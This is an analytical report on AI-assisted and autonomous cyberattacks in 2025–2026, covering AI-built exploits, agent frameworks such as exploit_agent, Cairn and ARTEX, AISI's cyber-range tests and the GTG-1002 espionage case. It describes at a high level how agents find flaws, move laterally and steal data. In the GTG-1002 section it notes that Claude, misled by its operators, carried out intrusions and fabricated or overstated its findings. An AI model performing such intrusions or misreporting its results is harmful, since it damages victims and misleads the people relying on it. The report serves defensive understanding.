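In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reported that it had, for the first time, found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI's help. Several criminal groups had planned to use the exploit against many targets at once. It was a short program that bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular browser-based tool for managing computer systems. GTIG told the tool's maker about the flaw and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began. Errors in the criminals' implementation probably also hindered them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

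GTIG has "high confidence" that the criminals used a model to find and exploit the flaw, although it doesn't think the model was Google's own Gemini. One reason for its confidence is that the program contained long teaching comments, a tidy textbook layout and a severity score that the model had apparently made up, since the flaw was still unknown and had no official score.

The other reason is the kind of flaw: the developer had hard-coded an exception into the login code that contradicted the purpose of the second check. Conventional scanning tools look for crashes or unsafe handling of input. This code had neither problem, so they would not have flagged it. A language model can interpret what the code is supposed to do and detect that the exception defeats that purpose.

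The program's style is strong evidence that a model wrote it, but much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. A person could have spotted the exception and asked a chatbot to write the program. The type of flaw makes it more plausible that a model found it, but human reviewers find mistakes like this too.

The exploit was also less powerful than the word "zero-day" may suggest, because it worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password. At Tarnbeck, it would have let an attacker get in with a stolen password that the second check had made useless.

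GTIG saw state-backed groups use models for more routine work on known flaws. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. GTIG thinks managing so many exploits would be impractical without AI. For a group with many targets, a reliable collection of n-day exploits may well be more useful than one zero-day that needs a password.

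### From assistance to exploit_agent

On 8 September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group said that it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines on real targets, but had seen people try to build them. Help Net Security describes a Chinese-linked espionage group that used Gemini to design a framework that would observe a target, reason about what to do next and act. The group was still trying to build it when Google disabled the group's accounts and other assets.

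GTIG reported on 16 November that this had changed. On a server that somebody had left open to the internet, its researchers found a framework called exploit_agent, which was connected to several language models. Some were commercial models and others ran on the operator's own hardware. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, the framework handled four stages in a row:

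- It compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch announcement.
- It looked for the flaw that the patch had fixed.
- It drafted an exploit for that flaw.
- It ran the exploit without waiting for anyone to approve it.

The server also held scripts for use after a break-in, which could explore a victim's internal network, guess passwords, install webshells (hidden programs that let an intruder return to a web server) and remove webshells that rival attackers had left. Public accounts don't establish whether the agents or a person chose and ran these scripts, so the finding of full automation applies only to the path from patch to exploit. Kumari's headline, *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*, could give readers the impression that a whole attack ran without people.

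The same server held stolen data, and GTIG inferred from traces of the victims that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. But the data could have come from other tools or from earlier manual break-ins. Cybersecurity360 points out that GTIG published no verified list of victims and no count of successful intrusions. The files also included an analysis of access controls in a WordPress plugin, which shows only that the system had examined that code. Without a count of attempts and successes, nobody outside Google can say what share of exploit_agent's attempts succeeded.

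The operator's identity is unknown as well. Comments in a configuration file were in Russian, but that is weak evidence of where the operator comes from. One comment labelled the language model keys as being for an "exploit_agent pilot", so the system may have been in testing. Another was an instruction to enter the keys "right here, not in the chat", which sounds like advice from a coding assistant that helped set up the system. If so, the operator may have needed less skill than the design suggests, though this is a guess from a single line.

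Google now expects "sophisticated" fully autonomous attacks three to six months after the November report, between mid-February and mid-May 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. The frameworks that GTIG has seen so far exploit fairly simple flaws. Unless Google specifies how difficult an attack must be to count as sophisticated, people could disagree in May about whether its forecast came true.

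### One hacker and 1,200 websites

The best figures on how often agents get into real companies come from a campaign that Reuters reported on 19 October 2026. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security firm NorForge, had been scanning the internet for exposed copies of Cairn, an open-source system that coordinates several agents to solve problems. From about 2 October, he found roughly two dozen copies that hackers were using maliciously, and he could watch their agents at work. Cairn's author has said it wasn't designed for hacking.

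The most prolific user was a Chinese-speaking hacker who began attacking e-commerce sites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan on 25 September. The hacker's instructions described the preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. The agents appeared to run on a mixture of DeepSeek's models and Anthropic's Claude Code. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, which carries the Reuters text, reports that by mid-October the agents had tried to enter more than 1,200 sites and breached more than 100. Fagerland estimated that they had used about $5,000 worth of tokens.

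These figures imply a success rate of roughly 8% (100 / 1,200). The hacker spent an average of about $4 per site attempted and $50 per site breached, including the cost of failed attempts. These averages cover only tokens, not servers, accounts or the hacker's time.

A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours. A hundred would add up to 2,300 hours, but only about 500 hours passed between 25 September and mid-October, so agents must have worked on several sites at once. If the failed attempts took just as long, the hacker would have needed about 55 attempts running at any moment, although the agents may have given up on many sites much sooner. A skilled person could not have kept up with even the successful break-ins, and paying one for 23 hours would cost far more than $50.

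The $50 is an average, so a hacker couldn't count on getting into Tarnbeck for that price. The agents tried 1,200 sites and got into those where they could find a weakness, but more than 90% had not been breached as of mid-October. Repeating the attack on a site without such a weakness might cost another $4 each time and achieve nothing. This kind of campaign is more useful to a criminal who will take any victim than to a spy who needs a particular company.

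The agents sometimes did more than check for old, well-known flaws. In one case they found no weakness in a large company's public application, so they searched digital records for related systems and found a control panel that was open to the internet. They discovered a subtle flaw in how the panel processed data and, after hours of trial and error, reported that they could make the server run their commands. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, said such solutions were "not straightforward" to come up with. He had assumed that hacking agents would need some supervision.

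But "breached" can mean many things, and the best-known victims described limited damage. Deere, which makes farm equipment, said it had taken "necessary remediation actions" and had "no indication that sensitive information was accessed". SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the agents had reached a standalone site that held only product support information, and that it had contained the threat. The engine maker Cummins was still investigating a report of a possible attack on a supplier's website. Two smaller businesses confirmed that hackers had compromised them, and the other victims didn't reply to Reuters.

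The companies' descriptions are plausible, because a support site or a supplier's website is often separate from a company's main network. Still, companies have good reason to play down a break-in, and an early investigation can miss theft. Reuters could not establish how much data the agents took, if any. The campaign is therefore strong evidence that agents can get into many websites cheaply, but weak evidence that they could then take over the companies behind them.

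Fagerland saw this campaign because the hacker had left Cairn open to the internet. GTIG found exploit_agent on an open server, and the agent Unit 42 described exposed its own files. All three operators made a basic mistake, so these cases may be poor evidence about careful attackers, who could be more skilled and would be harder to count.

GTIG's "first" refers to what its own researchers had observed, so it doesn't establish that exploit_agent was the first system of its kind. Four weeks before the report on exploit_agent, Reuters published Fagerland's findings on the Cairn campaign, which described agents that carried out intrusions from start to finish without human help. But both discoveries came within about ten weeks of GTIG's earlier statement that it had seen no fully autonomous pipelines, and the Cairn campaign began only 17 days after that statement.

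### How far AI explains the rise in exploited flaws

If agents make flaws easier to find and exploit, the numbers of disclosed and exploited flaws should eventually rise. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) examined flaws made public from January 2025 to August 2026. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 different flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) gives the monthly averages.

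| Flaws that GTIG saw attackers exploit | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All flaws, average per month | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days, average per month | 8 | 11 |
| Flaws that GTIG rates high-risk, total | 28 | 75 |

Subtracting the zero-days from all exploited flaws leaves about 2.5 n-days a month in 2025 and 7 in 2026. N-days therefore account for about 60% of the increase, which agrees with GTIG's view that they drove most of it. August alone had 22 zero-days. If the average over eight months was 11, the other seven months averaged only about 9.4, not much above the 2025 level.

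Each flaw counts once in these numbers, whether attackers used it against one company or thousands. The numbers are also small. GTIG saw only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, or about one in 431, used in attacks. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports GTIG's warning that one busy group of attackers or a software maker's release schedule can noticeably change a monthly total. The August jump in zero-days could therefore be the start of a trend or limited to that month.

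Defenders' use of AI probably accounts for a good deal of the growth in disclosures, since defenders report the flaws they find so that makers can fix them. GTIG can't measure that share accurately because public records have no standard label for flaws found by AI, and cloud companies often fix such flaws without publishing them.

Among the flaws that GTIG thinks AI probably found, 50% let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. GTIG thinks the difference largely reflects where researchers point their agents, often at important infrastructure and the boundaries between levels of access, so it doesn't mean that AI is especially good at finding dangerous flaws.

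Flaws that defenders find with AI can still help attackers, because each one leads to a patch or an announcement that attackers can study. An AI research agent from Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure, and five more followed within seven days. GTIG regards such cases as an early sign and not yet an established trend. We can't infer from the attackers' speed whether they used AI themselves.

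Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) states that AI is "measurably changing" the pace of discovery and exploitation. The claim about exploitation is stronger than the evidence allows. GTIG measured a rise in n-days but not AI's share of it, and in explaining the rise says only that it is "possible" that attackers find AI more useful for analysing patches than for discovering zero-days. To estimate AI's share, researchers would need to know which attackers used models and how quickly those groups worked before they did.

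Steve Povolny of the security firm Exabeam told ITPro that the small rise in zero-days has two possible explanations. Either models are good with known flaws but can't yet find many important new ones, or attackers are using AI to find new ones and keeping them secret. He considers secrecy less likely because so many researchers are looking for zero-days with AI. That argument is weaker for spies, who may use a zero-day against only a few targets and can wait months before using it. The data end in August 2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out, so they can't show how newer models will affect the number of zero-days.

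## Moving through a network and taking control

### What an agent has to do once it is inside

The first machine an attacker enters is rarely the one they want. An agent that breaks into Tarnbeck's customer portal controls one program on one server, usually with only the rights that program needs. The pump designs are on a file server elsewhere in the network, and only a few employees can open them. The agent must move from the portal's server to the file server, which is called lateral movement. It probably also has to gain more rights, which is called privilege escalation, because the portal's account can't read the designs.

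The agent first maps the network. From outside, it could see only the few Tarnbeck machines that face the internet. From the portal's server, it can find out which internal machines respond, what software they run and which accounts have signed in recently. It then looks for credentials, such as a password in a settings file or a session that an administrator left open. Each credential works on only some machines, so the agent has to work out what it can do with each one, choose the next machine and start mapping again from there.

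An intruder who lacks a credential can sometimes exploit a software flaw instead. In September 2026, Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra had found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used open-source database system and written a working exploit for it. Anyone who could connect to a vulnerable server over the network could use the flaw, and intruders who already have a foothold often can. The exploit ran code with only the database program's rights, so an intruder would need a further step to gain administrator control of the machine.

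All this produces a lot of information that the agent has to keep track of. After a few hours at Tarnbeck, an agent might know of 60 machines and 14 accounts, and have a list of passwords that worked in one place and failed in another. If it forgets that a password failed, it may try that password again and lock the account. If it forgets where it found an administrator's name, it may miss the one connection that leads to the file server. A puzzle with a single hidden flag barely tests such record-keeping.

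In a company that runs on Windows, the most valuable target is usually Active Directory, Microsoft's system for storing the list of users, machines and permissions and for checking logins. It runs on servers called domain controllers. Public Sector Network's *Two decades on, Active Directory requires a modern defence strategy* quotes guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to that guidance, which covers 17 common techniques for attacking the directory, control of it gives an attacker privileged access to every system and user it manages, including email and file servers. An agent that took over Tarnbeck's directory could give itself access to the file server instead of having to find a password for it.

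Attackers have used AI to help with these steps in real intrusions, although a person often seems to have made the decisions. AWS described an attacker who broke into FortiGate devices in many countries. Companies use these devices as firewalls and for remote access. The attacker copied their full settings, which contained credentials and information about the layout of the victims' networks. This one theft gave the attacker much of what they would otherwise have had to find by mapping the networks and searching for credentials. The attacker then signed in to the internal networks, compromised Active Directory and tried to reach the backups, as ransomware gangs do before they encrypt anything.

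AWS compared the attacker's use of AI to an assembly line that lets less skilled workers produce at scale. The security firm Arete concluded more cautiously that AI makes attackers more efficient but doesn't replace technical skill. Both views can be right if AI mainly let the attacker try more networks and give up on the difficult ones.

Ankura's *AI-Assisted Threat Actors Accelerate Active Directory and Cloud Attacks* describes an intrusion from June 2026 in which the attacker already had working credentials for a Windows server. The attacker ran a script that listed the network's domain controllers, users, computers and groups in a tidy report. A model seems to have written this script, which handled one step of the intrusion. Reading such a report, deciding where to go next and carrying on for hours is much harder for an agent, and most of the evidence on whether agents can do this comes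 from tests.

### Turning plans into commands

In 2025, Singer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published one of the first careful tests of this ability. They built ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines and asked the leading models of the time to achieve goals that required moving through several machines. The models had ordinary tools and the best prompting methods then available, but they could not carry out the attacks on their own. They often sent commands irrelevant to the goal, or chose a sensible action but got the command wrong.

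The researchers then added a scaffold called Incalmo, which let models request actions such as scanning a network, taking over a particular machine or copying its data, without writing the commands themselves. Incalmo translated each request into specific commands, ran them and returned the results. With Incalmo, models achieved at least some of their goals in nine of the ten networks. Even small, cheap models achieved all their goals in five.

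The change in results shows that the models of 2025 could already plan parts of a network attack that they couldn't carry out. It also shows that Incalmo supplied much of the skill. Its designers had decided in advance which actions an attacker would need and had built reliable ways to perform them, so a model with a good plan could still have failed on a network that required some other action.

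Incalmo is now less useful for measuring the best models, which can write most of the commands themselves, but it is still a useful guide to what attackers can do with weaker ones. If a good scaffold can make up for a model's weakness at writing commands, an attacker may not need the most capable model, and once one person has built the scaffold, others can copy it.

### The Last Ones and the arithmetic of long attacks

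AISI's range The Last Ones gives models much less help. According to AISI, the agent starts at initial network access and has to complete 32 steps to control the whole network.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports ten attempts by each leading model, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the range, which it did in three of its ten attempts.

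A success rate of 30% may sound unreliable, but an agent has to be very reliable at each step to achieve it. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard, that success at one doesn't affect the others, and that any failure ends the run. If p is the chance of completing a step, then

p³² = 0.30, so p = 0.30^(1/32) ≈ 0.963

The agent would have to succeed at each step about 96% of the time.

In practice an agent can recover from a failure, so it doesn't need to get each step right the first time. An agent that succeeded on 80% of its tries would finish fewer than one run in a thousand if it had only one try at each step. With two tries per step, it would complete each step 96% of the time and finish 27% of its runs. With three, it would finish about 77%. Recovery can therefore matter more than first-time accuracy, at least on a range where a failed try only uses up tokens.

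AISI's results show that the steps can't all be equally hard. If they were, and no recovery were possible, Mythos Preview's failed runs should have stopped after about 12 steps on average. But the ten runs averaged 22 steps, and three of them reached step 32, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18. The agent probably handled the early steps well and got stuck on a few hard ones later. In that case, the 96% figure describes the whole chain fairly well without reliably predicting success at any one step, and an attacker who could get past one or two obstacles by hand might raise the success rate considerably.

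A month later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in training. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes AISI's results, in which the model succeeded in six of ten attempts at The Last Ones and three of ten at Cooling Tower, an industrial range that no model had finished before. A 60% success rate implies a success rate of about 98.4% per step. The chance of failing at a step would therefore have fallen from 3.7% to 1.6%, a drop of only 2.1 percentage points that doubles the number of successful attacks.

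Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the newer checkpoint was better at The Last Ones. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still come out ahead by three or more runs nearly one time in five by chance. The result on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely, because the earlier version had never passed it, according to The Decoder.

The Decoder reports that by July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 had nearly completed the full simulation. The Last Ones could still separate weak models from strong ones, but it had little room left to measure further progress among the best. After the April test, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. AISI also said that it needed harder ranges.

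### Zero Energy

AISI published results on 1 December 2026 from a much harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built the range with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design.

The network has separate Active Directory systems for the corporate, management and research parts of the company, so an intruder who takes over one doesn't automatically control the others. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, which makes their passwords less likely to be left on ordinary machines. The network also signs or encrypts its internal traffic and runs automated protection on its computers.

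Each agent started on a machine with access to the network but no login credentials. Help Net Security explains that the agent's goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. To prove this, it had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the main administrator account there. The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the agent this goal and no further instructions. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

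| Model | Completed runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, the figures in most headlines. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested a pre-release version between 10 and 13 November.

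Some coverage compared the five-hour run with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time taken to build a test with the time taken to pass it. A more useful comparison would be with the time skilled human attackers need to solve Zero Energy.

GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly completed The Last Ones, a range with a planted route, but it failed every time on a better-defended range without one. A high score on the easier range therefore didn't predict success on the harder one. However, AISI accepts that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

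AISI's technical report describes how the successful agents formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. This work drew on cryptography and the internals of operating systems and network protocols. AISI had not seen such behaviour in its earlier ranges. The designers of the Incalmo scaffold had supplied its tools in advance. About 18 months later, agents were making their own tools for problems that nobody had prepared them for.

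### How far twelve out of twelve goes

Twelve successes in 12 runs don't establish that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds. An agent with a true success rate of r would solve the range 12 times in a row with probability r¹². To find the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, we can look for the rate at which this would happen only 2.5% of the time:

r¹² = 0.025, so r = 0.025^(1/12) ≈ 0.735

The results are therefore compatible with any true rate from about 74% to 100%. The lower end is about 72% for GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded 11 times. Even 74% would be high for this kind of network. At that rate, an attacker who could try twice would succeed 93% of the time.

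The interval reflects only chance variation across the 12 runs, all on the same network. To estimate how often the model would succeed against other networks, AISI would need to test it on many different hardened networks.

The most awkward problem is that the range's router was misconfigured. An agent could send traffic that appeared to come from inside the network, and so reach protected internal services and domain controllers without first taking over the outward-facing machines. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this as "a position of assumed compromise", in which a test starts as if the attacker already has a foothold.

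Zero Energy therefore provides little evidence about initial access. It provides better evidence about what happens afterwards, although the mistake probably made that part easier too. An intruder on Tarnbeck's portal server might have to go through two or three other machines to reach a domain controller, whereas these agents could contact one from the start. They still had no credentials and had to break into the services they reached. The next version of the range will isolate the network better and include separate tests for agents that start outside and inside it.

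Real networks contain mistakes like this one, so the result still matters to defenders. But AISI wanted to test whether an agent could defeat a carefully built network, and the range was built less carefully than intended.

Several other conditions made the agents' work easier:

- AISI had switched off the developer's cyber safeguards.
- No security team or AI system watched the network or responded to the attack.
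- AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections because they worked badly in the simulation. One of them, Credential Guard, keeps login secrets where an intruder can't easily copy them.
- The machines had no security updates from September 2026 or later, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

The lack of a security team matters most for an attack that takes 15 hours, because a team would have had that long to notice it. The absence of Credential Guard helped the agents only to the extent that their routes relied on secrets it would have protected. Many companies are two months behind on updates, so the range may have been quite realistic in that respect.

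Other conditions made the test harder than a real attack might be. The agents had no internet access, so they couldn't look up recent research or download new tools. Nobody guided them when they got stuck. AISI thinks a better scaffold, a larger budget or human help could improve the results. Engadget reports that AISI also thinks the models' abilities probably exceed what it has published.

The network's small size could have helped or hindered the agents. It had no cloud systems, real users or old, forgotten equipment, so the agents had less to search through but also fewer careless passwords and neglected servers to exploit. The goal was also narrow, because an agent that recovers one administrator's password hash shows that it can take control of the research systems without having to find valuable data, stay hidden for a month or do any damage.

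Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* claims the tests show that the Astra models are far better than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. That may be true, but AISI has published no result for Mythos Preview on Zero Energy, so the claim compares different models on different ranges. AISI plans to test other developers' models on Zero Energy.

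Peter Haigh of the NCSC interpreted the result more carefully. He considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. The test supports this fairly well because, as Haigh noted, many real networks are probably less secure than Zero Energy, but it doesn't show how large that share is. He also said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

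### ARTEX in real networks

While AISI was testing the most capable models under controlled conditions, criminals were already using agents that ran on cheaper models. The FBI's alert of 13 November 2026 describes ARTEX, an open-source framework that a user called Autumn-27 released on the code-sharing site GitHub in July. The FBI says attackers have used it against organisations around the world since at least August.

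ARTEX has the planner-and-workers design described in the first section. This design suits lateral movement because one agent can examine a newly captured machine while another tries a stolen password elsewhere, and the planner can combine their findings. The operator can follow the agents' work in a web browser.

The ARTEX framework contains no language model of its own. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it can connect to Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi. The FBI examined copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled and found that these copies mostly used models from DeepSeek's Flash family, which are cheap and reasonably capable and showed no obvious safeguards against this use.

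Even DeepSeek's larger V4-Pro trailed Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones, so attackers who use a Flash model are using one far weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra, yet they still get into real organisations. The simplest explanation is that many real networks are easier to take over than AISI's ranges. ARTEX's design may also make up for some of the model's weaknesses, as Incalmo did for small models in 2025, and human operators may do some of the difficult work. The FBI's finding covers only which models attackers use most, so a less common model could account for a larger share of the successful attacks.

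According to the FBI, some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. That time isn't comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's best run on Zero Energy, which took longer. An ARTEX operator can choose among many targets and will be quickest where the defences are poor. "Privileged access" can also mean administrator rights on one system, which is much less than control of a protected directory. The FBI's figure covers only some intrusions and leaves out how many others took days or failed, so defenders can use it to judge how fast an attack can be, but not how fast attacks usually are.

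Attackers gain from scale as well as speed. The security firm CrowdStrike reported about 140 targets in 11 days, or nearly 13 a day. Not every target is necessarily a victim, so this number measures the attackers' reach more than their success. Still, a small group would struggle to study 13 organisations a day by hand, let alone attack them. Similarly, the FBI says ARTEX lets a few people run several campaigns at once by automating the slow work of surveying systems and trying exploits.

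The FBI found ARTEX particularly effective against systems that receive less attention than a company's main products, such as supplier portals, the servers behind mobile apps, tools for sales staff, and old services that nobody has switched off. Tarnbeck's file-transfer server would be another example. A human attacker might ignore it because it holds nothing valuable, but an agent can check with little effort whether it gives access to other systems. ARTEX can also map which organisations trust each other, so an intruder can get into a larger company through a weaker supplier. Its users have stolen personal data from South Korean financial institutions and reached customers of the software company ConnectWise through a backup service.

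ARTEX's creator removed the original code from GitHub in October 2026 because of the widespread abuse. The creator said it was only for authorised testing and denied any part in the attacks. By then, other people had made their own versions, including ScopeWeaver and the commercial ARTEX PRO. If someone runs one of these versions with an open-weight model, neither GitHub nor the model's developer can stop them. According to an Infosecurity Magazine headline, Censys, a company that scans the internet, found far more ARTEX activity than the reported campaigns account for.

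The FBI says that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. The NCSC has been more restrained about such tools. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the agency has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but that the weaknesses they exploited weren't new and the tools gave attackers nothing that ordinary criminals lacked. The attacks did become faster, more persistent and cheaper. Both agencies could be right, since gaining the abilities of an ordinary criminal is a large step for a beginner, but it leaves defenders facing more attackers of a kind they already knew.

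ARTEX also produces noisy traffic that may set off alarms, but this is a serious weakness only if someone responds at once. If an agent starts on Tarnbeck at 2 a.m. and has privileged access by 5 a.m., staff who first see the alarm when the office opens at 9 a.m. are four hours too late.

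## Stealing data and credentials

### From the file server to a buyer

An intruder who controls Tarnbeck's file server still has to find data worth stealing, get permission to read it, move it out (exfiltration) and make use of it. Any of these steps can fail. The intruder may find the pump designs but have no account that can open them, or copy ten years of invoices that nobody wants to buy.

Controlling a machine doesn't necessarily give an attacker the right to read the data on it. A server's administrator may be unable to open an encrypted database, while a junior salesperson with no special rights can look up every customer. The salesperson's password may therefore be more useful than the administrator's to an agent stealing customer records.

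Language models help most with finding the valuable data. A person who looked at one document a minute would need more than 3,300 hours to go through a file server holding 200,000 documents. Searching for a word such as "contract" is faster, but it misses a bid saved under the customer's nickname and returns thousands of irrelevant letters. A model can read each document and judge whether a competitor would want it. Agents can also split the work, with one reading the sales folder while another reads the engineering folder. Errors matter less than they do during a break-in, because an agent that overlooks 5% of the valuable documents still finds the other 95%.

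The intruder can sort the documents before or after copying them. If they copy everything and sort it on their own computers, Tarnbeck can't see the sorting but could notice the large transfer. If an agent sorts the documents on the server, the transfer can be small, but the server's log may show one account opening thousands of files overnight.

A company can notice a transfer of stolen data by its size, destination or timing. Size is a more useful clue for a folder of design drawings than for customer records. If each record takes up a kilobyte, 67,000 of them total 67 megabytes, about as much as a few minutes of video. The destination is a weaker clue if the data goes to an online service that staff use every day. Password transfers are the hardest to detect because hundreds of passwords fit on a page.

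### The GTG-1002 campaign

The most detailed public account of a model sorting stolen data concerns GTG-1002, the espionage group that built its operation around Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign, which the company detected in mid-September 2025, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the affected organisations.

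Human operators chose the targets and misled Claude about the purpose of the work. Claude then surveyed several targets at once, keeping a separate record for each. It needed the operators' approval to move from surveying a target to attacking it, and later to use stolen credentials to reach other systems. The operators also decided which data to take and keep.

Anthropic reports that Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it, while the human operator spent 2 to 10 minutes on that stage. Stealing from a database took 2 to 6 hours of Claude's time and 5 to 20 minutes of the operator's. In the database theft, Claude signed in with stolen credentials, worked out how the database was organised and copied account details and scrambled passwords. It then sorted the results by value to an intelligence service and wrote a summary for the operator.

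In that example, Anthropic lists the download to a "local system" before the human approval. If that system belonged to the attackers, the data had already left the victim by the time a person looked at it, so the operators' approval decided only what the group would keep.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the pace of requests, which reached several operations per second, and on Claude taking in far more data than it wrote back. A model explaining things to a human reader would have written more. This is good evidence that nobody was approving each action, but it doesn't produce a percentage by itself, and Anthropic gives no formula for one. In the two examples with times, people account for only about 3–5% of the hours if we pair the shortest times with each other and the longest with each other.

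The estimate may also be too high for the whole campaign, because Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude. If members of the group spent weeks building the framework or studying the stolen files without Claude, the human share doesn't include that work.

Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions among the 30 or so targets. It believes this is the first documented case of an AI agent getting into important intelligence targets, including major technology companies and government agencies. But it doesn't name the targets or list technical traces, such as the addresses the attackers used, that other defenders could look for in their own logs. Outsiders therefore have to rely largely on Anthropic's word for the number of victims and the degree of automation.

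Claude also made things up and frequently overstated its findings. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented public information as a critical discovery. An attacker can test a password by trying to log in, but someone who knows the subject has to read a public document to recognize that it isn't secret. Anthropic concludes that the attackers had to check all of Claude's results carefully. It's hard to see how they did this in reviews of 20 minutes or less, so they may have done more checking that Anthropic didn't see, or let some errors through.

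Outside critics have questioned the interpretation of the case as well as the evidence. In *Anthropic Report Contrasts AI Fears to New AI Efficiencies*, written for the security company Splunk, Baccio denies that the case marks the start of fully autonomous attacks. He argues that the group used the model like a "junior operator" within its existing automation, and that the model sped up known techniques without adding new ones. The group's reliance on ordinary open-source tools supports this view. Baccio expects attackers to do the same work five to ten times as fast, but he gives no measurements to support this, and Splunk sells software for detecting attacks.

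Baccio's point about Claude's record-keeping deserves more attention than the argument about autonomy. Claude kept organised notes on every system, credential and file it found, and Anthropic has evidence that the group later handed its access to other teams. A team that takes over a well-documented intrusion doesn't have to repeat the search, so a victim may face new intruders who already know its network well.

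### Credentials in bulk

A stolen credential is useful to more people than a stolen pump design, because anyone who wants to get into the system it opens can use it. An agent can test within seconds whether the credential works.

Thieves can also use stolen credentials to get from one organisation into others. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes intruders who collect long-lived login tokens. A program or browser uses such a token to show that its user has already signed in, so a thief who has it may not need the password or the second login check. Some of these intruders steal keys from a software provider and use them to enter its customers' systems.

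Many credentials are stored in ordinary text, where a model can find them. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft* covered research by the security firm Arctic Wolf on AntiFox, a modified version of the attack framework ARTEX. Intruders who had already broken into web servers used AntiFox to search application files and settings for database passwords and other secrets, then tried some of the passwords on internal databases. In other cases, they started with working AWS credentials from elsewhere and searched the victim's cloud account for data they could access.

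The fastest known mass theft of this kind is the six-hour campaign from spring 2026, which Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated. The attacker, who probably wanted money, first broke into one organisation's cloud systems and then ran a group of agents from there, which made the attack traffic appear to come from a legitimate company. According to Help Net Security, the agents managed the search for vulnerable systems, fixed problems and changed the addresses they worked from without manual help. ITPro adds that the attacker had prepared instruction files for the agents to follow.

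The attacker obtained thousands of other organisations' credentials in six hours. Even 2,000 would be more than five a minute. That time includes planning and building the campaign as well as running it, so it's a better measure of the time AI can save than the length of the theft alone. It excludes the first break-in, and also the writing of the instruction files if the attacker did that earlier. The coverage doesn't give the number of credentials that worked or the number the attacker later used.

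Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* puts the median time that intruders went unnoticed in 2025 at 14 days overall and 122 days in espionage cases. A defender who takes 14 days to notice a six-hour theft can't interrupt it, and can only replace the stolen credentials quickly to limit what the thief gains.

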